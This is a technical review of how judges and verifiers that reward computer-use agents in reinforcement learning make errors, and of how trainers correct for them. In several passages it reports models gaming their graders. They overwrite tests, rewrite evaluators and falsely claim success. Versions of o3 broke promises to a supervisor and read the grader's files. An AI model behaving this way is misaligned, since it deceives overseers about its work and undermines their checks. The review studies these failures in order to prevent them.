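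Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the tests. Two of the eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to do this, and their true performance stalled. Khalifa and colleagues also trained six models on recorded solutions before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of those solutions contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. GUI agents are also often trained on demonstrations first, so a judge's false positives could enter training before reinforcement learning begins.

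When a trigger is rare, chance affects whether a model learns to exploit it. In an experiment by Li and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi also review, a model was trained on mathematics with a vulnerable judge ten times under the same set-up, and it collapsed in five of the runs. The model found the trigger, and training reinforced it, in only some runs. A single stable run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

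How much a shortcut gains also depends on how often real attempts succeed. If most succeed, a shortcut adds little, but if nearly all fail, an accepted shortcut may be the only rewarded run in its group and get a very large advantage. In another coding experiment in the review, by Wu and Tang, models were able to rewrite their evaluator. They tried this and failed at first, then tried again and succeeded, most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

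Long GUI tasks combine several of these conditions. Agents already end most completed runs by claiming success, real successes are rare at first, and model judges most often err by accepting unfinished work. Choosing tasks that the agent can sometimes complete makes it more likely to learn to finish the work instead of just claiming success.

### Models that learn to follow the grader

In the cases so far, the agent found triggers by trial and error, but a model that reasons about how its work will be graded may try to satisfy the grader from the start. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning strengthens this tendency. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training.

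Researchers trained two copies of each version of the model on invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished by any means. Since both copies started from the same model, a difference in their behaviour shows how far the model follows the preference attributed to the grader.

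In one coding test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

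Training that explicitly rewards cheating appears to make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Those beliefs shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

These experiments used coding and office-style dilemmas, not GUI agents, and how much a model attends to its grader varies between settings. If the tendency carries over, how often a trigger occurs initially would be a poor guide to risk, because the agent could work out what the grader checks and adapt to it on new tasks. In tests designed to reveal such behaviour, some of the o3 versions searched for the grader's files and read them in up to a third of attempts. A desktop agent could do the same if its checker's files were on the machine it controls.

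## Correcting for known error rates and discarding doubtful verdicts

A trainer who has measured a grader's error rates can rescale its rewards so that they are right on average. If the grader accepts a share a of failures, the average reward is a for a failure and a + J for a success. Subtracting a and dividing by J moves these averages to 0 and 1:

R̂ = (R − a) / J

Here R is the grader's reward (1 or 0) and R̂ is the corrected one. Suppose a grader accepts 20% of failures and rejects 5% of successes, so J is 0.75. An accepted run then scores (1 − 0.20)/0.75 = 1.067, and a rejected run scores −0.20/0.75 = −0.267. The averages come out as intended:

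success: 0.95 · 1.067 + 0.05 · (−0.267) = 1
failure: 0.20 · 1.067 + 0.80 · (−0.267) = 0

The correction does not make individual verdicts more accurate. A false positive still earns 1.067, the same as a real success. The corrected rewards also become noisier as J shrinks, because the rewards for accepted and rejected runs differ by 1/J. For a failed run, the standard deviation of the corrected reward is √(a(1 − a))/J.

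| Grader | J | Accepted run | Rejected run | Standard deviation for a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.75 | 1.07 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.80 | 1.11 | −0.14 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 1.05 | −0.47 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.46 | 1.00 | −1.16 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, hard set | 0.003 | 5 | −328 | 41 |

In the last row, one rejected run would outweigh dozens of accepted ones, and a small mistake in the measured rates could change the sign of J.

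### A test on three operating systems

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tests this correction on GUI agents. The judge, the small open model Qwen2-VL-7B, received only the instruction and the final screenshot, so the agent's account could not mislead it. The researchers wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on macOS, Windows and Linux. They used a third of the tasks, 840 per operating system, only to measure the judge's error rates against true labels. They trained the agent, UI-TARS, with PPO on the rest and on task descriptions from three public datasets.

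They trained either one agent for all three systems or a separate agent for each, with raw or corrected rewards, and tested the results on three benchmarks:

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent, raw rewards | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate agents, raw rewards | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
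| Separate agents, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Separate agents with corrected rewards did best on every benchmark, beating raw rewards by an average of 5.1 points. Raw rewards also improved performance on every benchmark. Sumyk and Kosovan write in their conclusion that they slightly lowered performance on OSWorld, but the paper's figures show a rise of at least 10 points.

### Why the gain is hard to explain

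The correction shifts every reward by the same amount and multiplies it by the same factor. GRPO cancels both changes when it normalises rewards by the group's mean and standard deviation, so its advantages stay the same as long as J is positive.

In PPO, the value model learns to predict the corrected rewards, so subtracting its baseline cancels the shift. The advantages are still scaled by 1/J, unless the software rescales them in each batch, as many PPO implementations do. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such changes make no difference to policy-gradient methods in expectation, though they may affect stability in practice.

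It is also odd that the correction added only 1.6 points for the shared agent, compared with 5.1 for the separate agents, because it had more scope to help the shared agent. Each separate agent had a single pair of error rates, so the correction could only shift and scale its rewards. The shared agent trained on three systems with different error rates, and correcting each system separately would also change how much each one counts in training.

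One possible explanation is discounting. Sumyk and Kosovan multiply the final reward by γ^T, where T is the number of steps and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ is below 1, a constant shift no longer cancels. With γ at 0.99 and a judge that accepts 20% of failures, a failed run earns an average raw reward of 0.18 if it ends after 10 steps and 0.12 after 50. Training on raw rewards therefore encourages failing quickly. The correction removes this incentive because failed runs then average zero reward at any length. Sumyk and Kosovan do not report γ, so the size of this effect is unknown.

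The factor 1/J could also have helped by making updates larger or by weakening any penalties that limit changes to the policy. A trainer could get the same benefit by changing the learning rate, without measuring any error rates.

The differences may also be partly due to chance. Sumyk and Kosovan give one score per set-up, with no repeated training runs or confidence intervals. On all 369 OSWorld tasks, a gain of 1.4 points is five tasks. Even the largest gain, 8.5 points on Windows, would have a margin of error of about 10 points on a benchmark of 200 tasks, not counting variation between training runs. A better test would train each set-up several times and add a control in which the trainer shifts and scales the rewards by arbitrary numbers.

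### What happens inside GRPO

Experiments in mathematics suggest how large chance differences can be. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that GRPO cancels the correction, but they also trained models with the correction inserted before normalisation. Those models should have matched the uncorrected ones, but in three comparisons they scored 3.7 points lower, 0.8 points higher and 0.3 points lower. El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the correction needs a further adjustment, but a step that leaves the advantages unchanged cannot cause a drop. Tiny numerical differences between runs are a more likely cause.

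The adjusted version replaces GRPO's standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be under a perfect grader. This changes the advantages because it gives some tasks more weight than others. With two real reward models, the adjusted version raised accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points, but these gains were smaller than the largest difference that appeared where there should have been none.

The estimate is also unreliable in small groups. One of the reward models accepted 22% of wrong answers and rejected 32% of right ones. If it accepts four of the five answers in a group, the estimated variance is negative. The software then substitutes a small positive number, which can make the group's advantages very large.

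El Mansouri and colleagues mostly used Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so the factor 1/J remains. In that setting, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points with real reward models. Because the optimizer rescales gradients, the factor's main effect is to weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, which a trainer could do directly. In one test with planted errors, a model trained with the correction reached 71.0%, while the same model trained on perfect rewards reached 65.7%. Recovering the signal lost to errors cannot explain a score higher than the one reached with perfect rewards.

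Measuring the error rates takes many labels. El Mansouri and colleagues used about 750 right and 750 wrong answers, enough to estimate J to within 0.11 by their cautious bound, or about half that by a standard approximation. But they made the wrong answers by changing numbers in right ones, and a grader may catch such mistakes more or less often than a model's own mistakes.

### A correction that needs only one rate

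*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops two corrections for GRPO and tests them in mathematics. The backward correction removes the bias from the reward, as the formula above does. The forward correction reweights each answer's contribution to the policy gradient so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect grader. This correction requires knowing only r, the share of successes that the grader rejects.

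A simple choice of weights shows why one rate can be enough. Give an accepted run the weight r and a rejected run the weight −(1 − r). The averages are then

success: (1 − r) · r − r · (1 − r) = 0
failure: a · r − (1 − a) · (1 − r) = −J

Successes have no effect on average and failures become less likely, which raises the success rate. The two weights differ by 1, however small J is, so they avoid the extreme values in the table above. In line with this, Cai and colleagues found that the forward correction stayed stable under heavier noise.

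These weights are the raw reward minus a constant, so subtracting a group's mean would turn them back into ordinary GRPO advantages. According to Gupta and Joshi, trainers therefore apply such corrections after GRPO's normalisation.

To estimate r during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule had rejected. This would suit hand-written GUI checkers, which err mostly by rejecting good work. In the earlier example of 100 web runs, the checkers accepted 17 and wrongly rejected 11. A trainer who found those 11 and treated all 17 accepted runs as successes would put r at 11/28, or 39%. Three of the accepted runs had failed, so the true figure is 11/25, or 44%.

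The forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the planted errors depended on the answer's format. With real graders, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. Gupta and Joshi also describe a simpler use of rechecking, by Xu and colleagues, in which a small model reviewed the rule's rejections and could overturn them. Unlike corrections based on average error rates, this method repairs individual verdicts. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.

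### Errors that a correction leaves in place

The forward correction failed when the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. No experiment has tested the forward or backward correction against an error that the agent can exploit.

The earlier example of early stopping shows why correcting with a single pair of error rates would probably fail there too. The judge accepted 90% of runs that stopped early, while real attempts succeeded 20% of the time. At first, the judge accepted only 1.1% of all failures, so the correction would barely change the rewards. Measuring the rates again later would not help. By the seventh round, the judge accepted 56% of failures, so an accepted run would score 1.0 and a rejected run −1.27. Early stops would then average +0.77 and real attempts −0.82. As long as J is positive,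 a single pair of rates cannot change which behaviour gets the higher average reward.

Using separate error rates for different kinds of run could give a correction that GRPO does not cancel. On OSWorld, judges appeared to accept more failures in long runs than in short ones, so an agent could gain by making its failed runs longer. With a separate correction for each length, long and short failures would both receive an average reward of zero. The trainer would have to know in advance which trait matters and label enough runs of each kind. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest separate rates for each application or type of task, but GRPO would cancel these too, because all the runs in a group attempt the same task.

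Error rates are more useful for estimating the agent's true success rate. If a judge accepts a share q of runs, the true success rate is (q − a)/J. With Claude Opus 4.8's error rates, an acceptance rate of 25% implies a success rate of about 17%, and an acceptance rate of 11% is consistent with no successes. Estimates pooled over enough attempts could help a trainer drop tasks on which nearly all the rewards are false. Rad and colleagues also recommend estimating J early, because more computing power cannot make up for a zero or negative J in a training run.

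### Votes among judges

Combining verdicts from several judges can correct individual mistakes if the judges make different ones. The best judges in OSReward share many of their errors, so a vote among three of them gained only about a point and cost several times as much as using one judge.

Sun and colleagues also measured agreement between the best judges. Cohen's kappa was about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two judges with 90% accuracy and independent errors would score about 0.64. Choosing judges from different developers does little to make their errors more independent, since average agreement was 0.73 within model families and 0.71 across them.

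At least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict for 99% of the runs. Sun and colleagues conclude that the right verdict is nearly always available, but that a vote cannot identify it. However, a pool with one judge that accepts everything and another that rejects everything would reach 100%, so the figure is little help in estimating how much a better voting method could improve the verdicts.

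Studies outside GUI work also found that judges' errors were strongly correlated. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes, and better ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Another study had more success by modeling the influences judges share. Neither study tested its method in reinforcement learning.

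### Rejecting or dropping the disputed runs

When two judges disagree about a run, the trainer can count it as a failure or leave it out of training. Suppose both judges have Claude Opus 4.8's error rates and share somewhat less than half of their errors. Both accept 5% of failures, and both reject 4% of successes. The table shows estimates of how many runs training would need to average out the noise as well as it would with a perfect grader, relative to the number needed with that grader. The estimates include dropped runs because the agent has already used machine time on them.

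| Rule | Agent succeeds 10% of the time | Agent succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.7 times as many | 1.8 times as many |
| Two judges, disputed runs count as failures | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Two judges, disputed runs dropped | 1.9 | 1.5 |

For the weak agent, both rules help about equally, raising the share of rewarded runs that are real successes from 48% to 66%. For the strong agent, counting disputed runs as failures is worse than using one judge, because most disputed runs are successes. Dropping them still helps, though it discards about a tenth of the runs.

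Plesner and colleagues recommend prioritising precision, while Rad and colleagues recommend raising J. Considering the agent's skill helps to reconcile this advice. Precision deserves more weight while the agent is weak, but a strict rule that suits the start of training can waste good runs later.

The calculation assumes random errors, so it overstates how reliable agreement is. If both judges wrongly accept a confident closing claim, they agree and the filter keeps the run. The remaining false positives are then the ones an agent can most easily learn to produce.

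Filtering also changes which tasks the agent learns from. When Sun and colleagues built training data for their own judge, they kept only the runs on which strong judges agreed, about 85% of the total, and dropped the ambiguous rest. An agent trained under such a filter would get little feedback on tasks whose outcome is hard to see, such as changes to a file no longer on screen.

A judge could also abstain when the record does not show the outcome, such as the size of a compressed image. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest this option for low-confidence verdicts. If the trainer leaves such runs out of the group, they have no effect on the policy. Training would then not reward a habit that makes runs hard to judge, but it would not discourage the habit either.

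Giving doubtful runs less weight may work better than dropping them. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment by Liao and colleagues in which a model's own majority answer served as the reference answer. A second verifier checked the answers, but only 25–39% of those it accepted were right. Weighting the votes by its verdicts still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding answers based on them made results worse.

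The weights can also come from the model's internal activations instead of a verdict. In the coding experiment where models could rewrite their evaluator, Wu and Tang identified an activation pattern that accompanied shortcuts. Reducing the advantage of runs with this pattern lowered the rate of cheating from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

### Occasional checks by a trusted grader

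A more reliable grader may be too slow or expensive to judge every run, but a trainer can use it on some training steps. In the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, training collapsed unless a perfect checker was used on every second step.

The early-stopping example suggests why so many checks were necessary. With the judge alone, an early stop earns 0.9 on average and a real attempt earns 0.2. If a perfect grader replaces the judge for a share k of the updates, an early stop earns 0.9 · (1 − k), which falls below 0.2 only when k exceeds 78%. If real attempts succeed half the time, k needs to exceed only 44%. The trainer therefore needs fewer trusted checks once the agent has some skill, or if training starts with easier tasks.

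Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge for every tenth update would cost about $430 in the modest training run that Sun and colleagues priced, which had 51,200 verdicts. But Opus is wrong on about a tenth of OSReward's runs, and cheaper judges make many of the same errors. Human labels are more reliable but much more expensive. Labelling and reviewing OSReward's 1,128 runs took roughly 800 hours, or about 43 minutes per run, including second and third opinions.

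Trusted labels are more useful for measuring the grader's errors. If people check 100 accepted runs and find 10 false positives, the true share of false positives among accepted runs is probably between 6% and 17%. Repeating the check during training would reveal a large change in this share, and the trainer could stop before the agent has learned much from the false rewards. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the grader's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted reward alongside the one used for training.

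The choice of runs to check also matters. In another mathematics experiment in their review, a model trained on its own majority answers, and the researchers supplied correct labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when they targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. For a GUI agent, sensible targets might be accepted runs that are unusually short or that end in a way that has recently become more common.

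Trainers can also use the errors they find to improve the judge. Li and colleagues had a mathematics judge that caused half of their training runs to collapse, so they retrained it on phrases that had fooled it. The average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets recurred with the retrained judges. A new search still found phrases that made the retrained judges accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers.

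## Graders that gather better evidence

Votes, corrections and filters work on verdicts a judge has already given, so they help little if the judge overlooked the decisive evidence or never had access to it. Developers have therefore changed how judges search the record of a run, trained them on failures that look like successes, and let them inspect the application after the agent has finished.

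### Writing the rubric before reading the run

The Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks from Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, grades each run against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. A model writes the rubric from the instruction alone, before the system reads the run. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that when an early version wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single call, the model chose criteria to suit what the agent had done.

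The early rubrics had other faults. For a task about finding a live music event and songs by its performers, the rubric also required ticket information and web links, so agents that did what the user asked could fail. In another task, the agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name, and it wrongly chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick. The improved rubric takes off points for that choice but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. Some criteria are conditional. If a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, the verifier decides after the run which criterion applies. Rosset and colleagues credit better rubrics with about half of their progress in matching human labels.

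Once the run has ended, the verifier takes these steps:

1. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the software keeps the most relevant few for every criterion.
2. A model notes what these screenshots show about the criterion.
3. A model scores the rubric from the agent's actions and text alone, then again with the evidence from the screenshots, which takes precedence.
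4. A separate pass looks for unwanted side effects, such as an agent putting a car part in the shopping cart when the user only wanted to compare shipping costs.
5. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Scoring the rubric twice helps expose invented claims. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, although the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. Grading a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, though most of them can be made in parallel.

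The verifier returns a process score as well as the outcome verdict. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned over the whole run, and it does not penalize the agent for obstacles outside its control. An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. With both results, trainers can excuse a run that hits one of the blocked websites discussed earlier without counting it as a success.

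On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 passed 63.5% of runs when graded on process and 39.9% when graded on outcome. Blocked sites may not explain the whole gap. An unrequested purchase can also contribute, because it only partly lowers the process score but almost always means failure on outcome.

### What the design adds to the model

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with the *WebVoyager* judge and WebJudge on runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled one set of 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web. The table gives Cohen's kappa and both error rates for the outcome verdicts.

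| Judge and model | Kappa, 140 runs | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Kappa, 106 runs | Successes rejected | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 24% | 45% | 0.13 | 12% | 60% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 44% | 10% | 0.36 | 18% | 28% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 33% | 22% | 0.26 | 12% | 40% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 57% | 7% | 0.31 | 29% | 26% |
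| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 32% | 1% | 0.58 | 31% | 8% |

On the 106 runs, pairs of human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, so the verifier matched people about as well as they matched one another.

The Universal Verifier's very low false positive rate comes partly from its underlying model, GPT-5.2. That model was one of the strictest judges in OSReward, and putting it into the WebVoyager judge cut the share of failures accepted from 45% to 10%. When Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier on GPT-5 and o3 instead, it agreed better with the human labels, at a kappa of 0.72, but accepted more failures.

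Comparing judges that all use GPT-5.2 isolates the effect of their design. On the 140 runs, J is 0.46 for the WebVoyager judge and 0.67 for the Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier's advantage is much smaller on the 106 runs, where J is 0.54 for the WebVoyager judge and 0.61 for the Universal Verifier.

The second comparison may be fairer, because the researchers developed the verifier on the first set. Its main designer spent three weeks and 32 experiments improving agreement with those 140 labels. But the second set is small. The published rates imply that only about 17 of its runs were successes, so changing two verdicts on those runs would shift the share of successes rejected by 12 points.

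The labels on the second set may also favour the verifier. Annotators judged each run twice, first on their own and then after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. In the first round, kappa was 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs that the annotators considered successful. In the second, kappa was 0.63 and the verifier rejected 35%. The figures in the table are closer to those from the second round.

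Annotators changed 34 outcome judgments between the rounds, 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes were clearly corrections. An agent looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 had set all the right filters but picked a car that was not the cheapest on the page, and an annotator noticed only after reading the verifier's explanation. Other annotators may have deferred to a confidently worded explanation. Showing them a few deliberately wrong explanations would have revealed how often that happened.

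The Universal Verifier's main weakness as a source of rewards is that it rejects about a third of successful runs. If its errors were random, it would still be a clear improvement over WebJudge with o4-mini. At the error rates from the 140 runs, the gap in expected advantage between a success and a failure is 2.5 for the Universal Verifier and 1.0 for WebJudge when the agent succeeds 10% of the time. When the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the gaps are 1.3 and 0.9.

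Rosset and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could design such a verifier. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the design principles and the program code, but none of the prompts. In about a day, it built a verifier that reached roughly 70% of the kappa of the human designer's version. When it started from the designer's finished prompts, it improved on them. Its changes were mostly small, such as adjusted thresholds and tighter wording for individual cases, while the designer had made the larger structural changes.

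### Finding the decisive screenshot

Evidence so far is mixed on whether more screenshots help a judge. Wan and colleagues tested one way extra screenshots might hurt. They took 123 runs that could each be judged from a single screenshot, and always gave that screenshot to a judge based on Qwen3-VL-8B. They then added either other screenshots from the same run or images of noise that took up the same number of tokens.

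Adding real screenshots lowered the judge's F1 score from 68 to 61. Its precision dropped from 56% to 45% while its recall rose slightly, so it was accepting more failed attempts. Adding noise images did no harm, and the score rose with more than eight of them, so a longer input cannot explain the decline. The content of the added screenshots must have interfered, perhaps because they showed steps that the agent had completed correctly.

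*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect for ZeroGUI, a simple judge that reads the last few screenshots. Giving it the last ten screenshots instead of the last two raised its accuracy from 79.1% to 85.0%, averaged over eight models. Recall rose from 70.7% to 84.9%, and precision stayed the same.

These results are compatible. In the test by Wan and colleagues, the judge always had the decisive screenshot, so extra screenshots could only distract it. In an ordinary run, the last two screenshots often don't show the proof of success, and a judge that reads ten is more likely to receive it. Ideally, a judge would search the whole run but read only a few images at a time.

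SeekJudge, the system that Wan and colleagues built, works this way. A single nine-billion-parameter model plays four roles:

- Condense compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a few lines about what changed.
- Ground works out which button or field the agent's click landed on.
- Seek reads the resulting timeline and either gives a verdict or chooses one screenshot and asks a question about it.
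- Analyze answers that question from the chosen screenshot alone.

Seek can use up to eight rounds of questions. In the spreadsheet example, it could find the step where the agent confirmed the page settings and check which orientation was selected. The model builds the timeline from screenshots and raw actions, so the agent's commentary should influence the verdict less than in judges that read the agent's reasoning.

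To train the model, Wan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the four roles on about 11,000 runs, then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the recorded inputs and outputs. On the web runs that Lù and colleagues labelled, the fine-tuned model had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 79.2%. Its F1 score was 76.6, compared with 67.1 for the hand-written checkers.

Wan and colleagues also built CUAStepBench, a benchmark of 278 difficult runs from 177 applications, with human labels. SeekJudge scored 74.2 on it, and the earlier CUAJudge scored 68.5 with GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 77.9 but cost about a hundred times as much. A human expert who judged the runs once, without seeing the labels, scored 82.2.

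Dividing up the work did not make an untrained small model reliable. With Qwen3-VL-8B in all four roles, precision on the web runs was 46.3%, so more than half of the runs it accepted had failed. The search for screenshots contributed less than the written timeline. In a test with stronger models on CUAStepBench, removing the rounds of questions lowered the F1 score from 74.9 to 72.6, and removing Condense as well lowered it to 67.1.

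So many model calls could slow training, because the trainer needs the verdicts before it can update the agent. Wan and colleagues reduced the delay by starting the judging during the run. While the virtual machine carries out an action, the processors that run the agent's model sit idle. Condense and Ground need only the screenshots and actions recorded so far, so the reward server runs them in these pauses. Only the questions and the verdict must wait until the run ends.

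This reduced the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction in training on three kinds of OSWorld task. The full round, including the agent's and the machine's work, fell from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds. Reading a few images at a time also keeps each request short. For a run with 52 screenshots, the largest request was about 12,000 tokens, compared with 80,000 for CUAJudge.

### Milestones and task-specific criteria

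*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into milestones. If the task is to take a photo, these might be reaching the camera preview and capturing the picture. One model selects the milestones, and another checks each of them against the screenshots before and after the relevant action. A third model looks for missing or overly lenient checks and can request more. A fourth weighs all the findings and gives the verdict.

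When Li and colleagues removed that last step and required every milestone to pass, the system accepted only 5% of the successful runs. Agents often recover from a failed step, and a strict count of milestones doesn't allow for this.

Adding a fault-finding reviewer makes the judge stricter. With Qwen3-VL-235B, it raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% and lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%. These figures imply that the share of failures accepted fell from about 15% to 6%, while the share of successes rejected rose from 12% to 18%. J barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.76.

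Li and colleagues prefer the stricter version because false positives reinforce bad behaviour. When errors are random, the stricter version raises the gap in expected advantage from 1.8 to 2.2 for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, but lowers it from 1.7 to 1.6 for one that succeeds 80% of the time.

Li and colleagues built OmniGUIRewardBench to test judges. It contains 1,409 runs from five existing benchmarks, and about half of the runs were successful. OS-Themis averaged 81.6% accuracy over eight models and ZeroGUI averaged 73.9%, but ZeroGUI received only the last two screenshots. Xiong and colleagues gave ZeroGUI ten screenshots and used a partly different set of models. In their test, ZeroGUI averaged 85.0% and OS-Themis 82.7%.

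The simpler judge also used fewer tokens per run with Qwen3-VL-8B, 71,000 compared with 173,000 for OS-Themis. OS-Themis still did better with some models, such as Qwen3.6-27B, where it scored 89.7% and ZeroGUI scored 85.0%.

Xiong and colleagues' own judge, AdaptRubric, adds explicit criteria to a simple reading of up to ten screenshots. It first assigns the instruction to one of eight categories, such as deleting items or sending messages, and retrieves a general rubric for it. A model then adds at most two checks for details of the instruction. For example, if a user wants text at the top of a note, one check would cover its position. On a task like this, other judges accepted a run in which the agent had put the text below the existing content.

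AdaptRubric averaged 86.7% accuracy and used 19,000 tokens per run. In a test with one model, removing both kinds of criteria lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 81.5%. AdaptRubric beat ZeroGUI with ten screenshots by 5.5 points on phone tasks and 4.9 on web tasks, but by less than half a point on any desktop system. The phone result may be somewhat inflated, because Xiong and colleagues developed the category rubrics partly on runs from the AndroidWorld benchmark, which also supplied the phone runs in the test.

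Small score differences on OmniGUIRewardBench are unreliable in any case, because its labels come from hand-written checkers. Wan and colleagues used about 1,000 of its runs for the comparison described earlier, in which a person agreed with Codex rather than the checkers on 48 runs. This suggests that at least 5% of the labels are wrong, which is more than the overall difference between AdaptRubric and ZeroGUI. A judge that made the same mistakes as the checkers would also score higher than one that graded those runs correctly.

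### Judging from video

The judge in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) receives only the user's instruction and a silent video with one frame per action. A false claim of success in the agent's closing message therefore cannot mislead it, although text the agent types on the screen still could.

High-resolution video produces more tokens than the model can handle in training, so the software discards large uniform areas, such as an empty background, and any small patch almost identical to the last one it kept at the same position. This leaves mainly the parts of the screen that changed. Discarding these areas allowed Song and colleagues to train an eight-billion-parameter model on 720p video instead of 360p, which raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%.

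Most public recordings of computer use show successful work, so the researchers had to create examples of failure. They asked GPT-5.2 to write a new instruction that was plausible for the screens in a recording but that the recording did not fulfil. The grader learned to reject these pairs of recording and instruction.

The video judge scored 84.7% on 789 held-out examples, compared with 80.3% for ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro and 75.0% for GPT-5.2. About a quarter of the examples were runs by real agents on Ubuntu, labelled by OSWorld's checkers. On these, the video judge scored 82.5%, the same as GPT-5.2 and below Seed-2.0 Pro's 85.1%. Its overall advantage came from the other examples, which included many of the artificial failures. The Ubuntu result is a better guide to how the judge would do in training, because an agent stopping halfway through a task is a different kind of failure from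 a recording paired with the wrong instruction.

### Training a judge to recognize false successes

Sun and colleagues trained two open models, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, to avoid the cost of the best judges. They mainly wanted the models to catch false successes, which are failed runs whose records look like those of completed tasks.

The team collected runs by agents from five model families and added public recordings. Several strong judges, given varying numbers of screenshots, produced about 322,000 verdicts on these runs. The team kept a run only if the judges were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest dissented. It also deliberately collected many genuine failures. The final training set has about 97,000 examples, each with a judge's written reasoning. Most of the reasoning comes from a single judge because mixing several styles made early training unstable.

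The models first learned to imitate the reasoning and verdicts. The researchers then looked for false successes that the models judged correctly in only some of their repeated attempts, and used GRPO to reinforce the correct verdicts. Such cases are useful because GRPO learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results, whether it is training a judge or an agent. The table compares the trained models with their starting versions.

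| Judge | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | J | Successes rejected, hard set | Failures accepted, hard set | J, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1% | 40.1% | 0.59 | 2.3% | 85.9% | 0.12 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.73 | 33.7% | 42.4% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6% | 25.5% | 0.67 | 16.3% | 63.1% | 0.21 |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 15.0% | 13.8% | 0.71 | 31.4% | 39.9% | 0.29 |

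The smaller model's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1% on the full OSReward set and from 39.4% to 60.2% on the hard set. Much of the gain on the hard set comes from the model becoming stricter, which raises accuracy there because 70% of the runs are failures. J remains low on the hard set. Training balanced the larger model's errors more than it reduced them, and afterward the larger model was hardly better than the smaller one.

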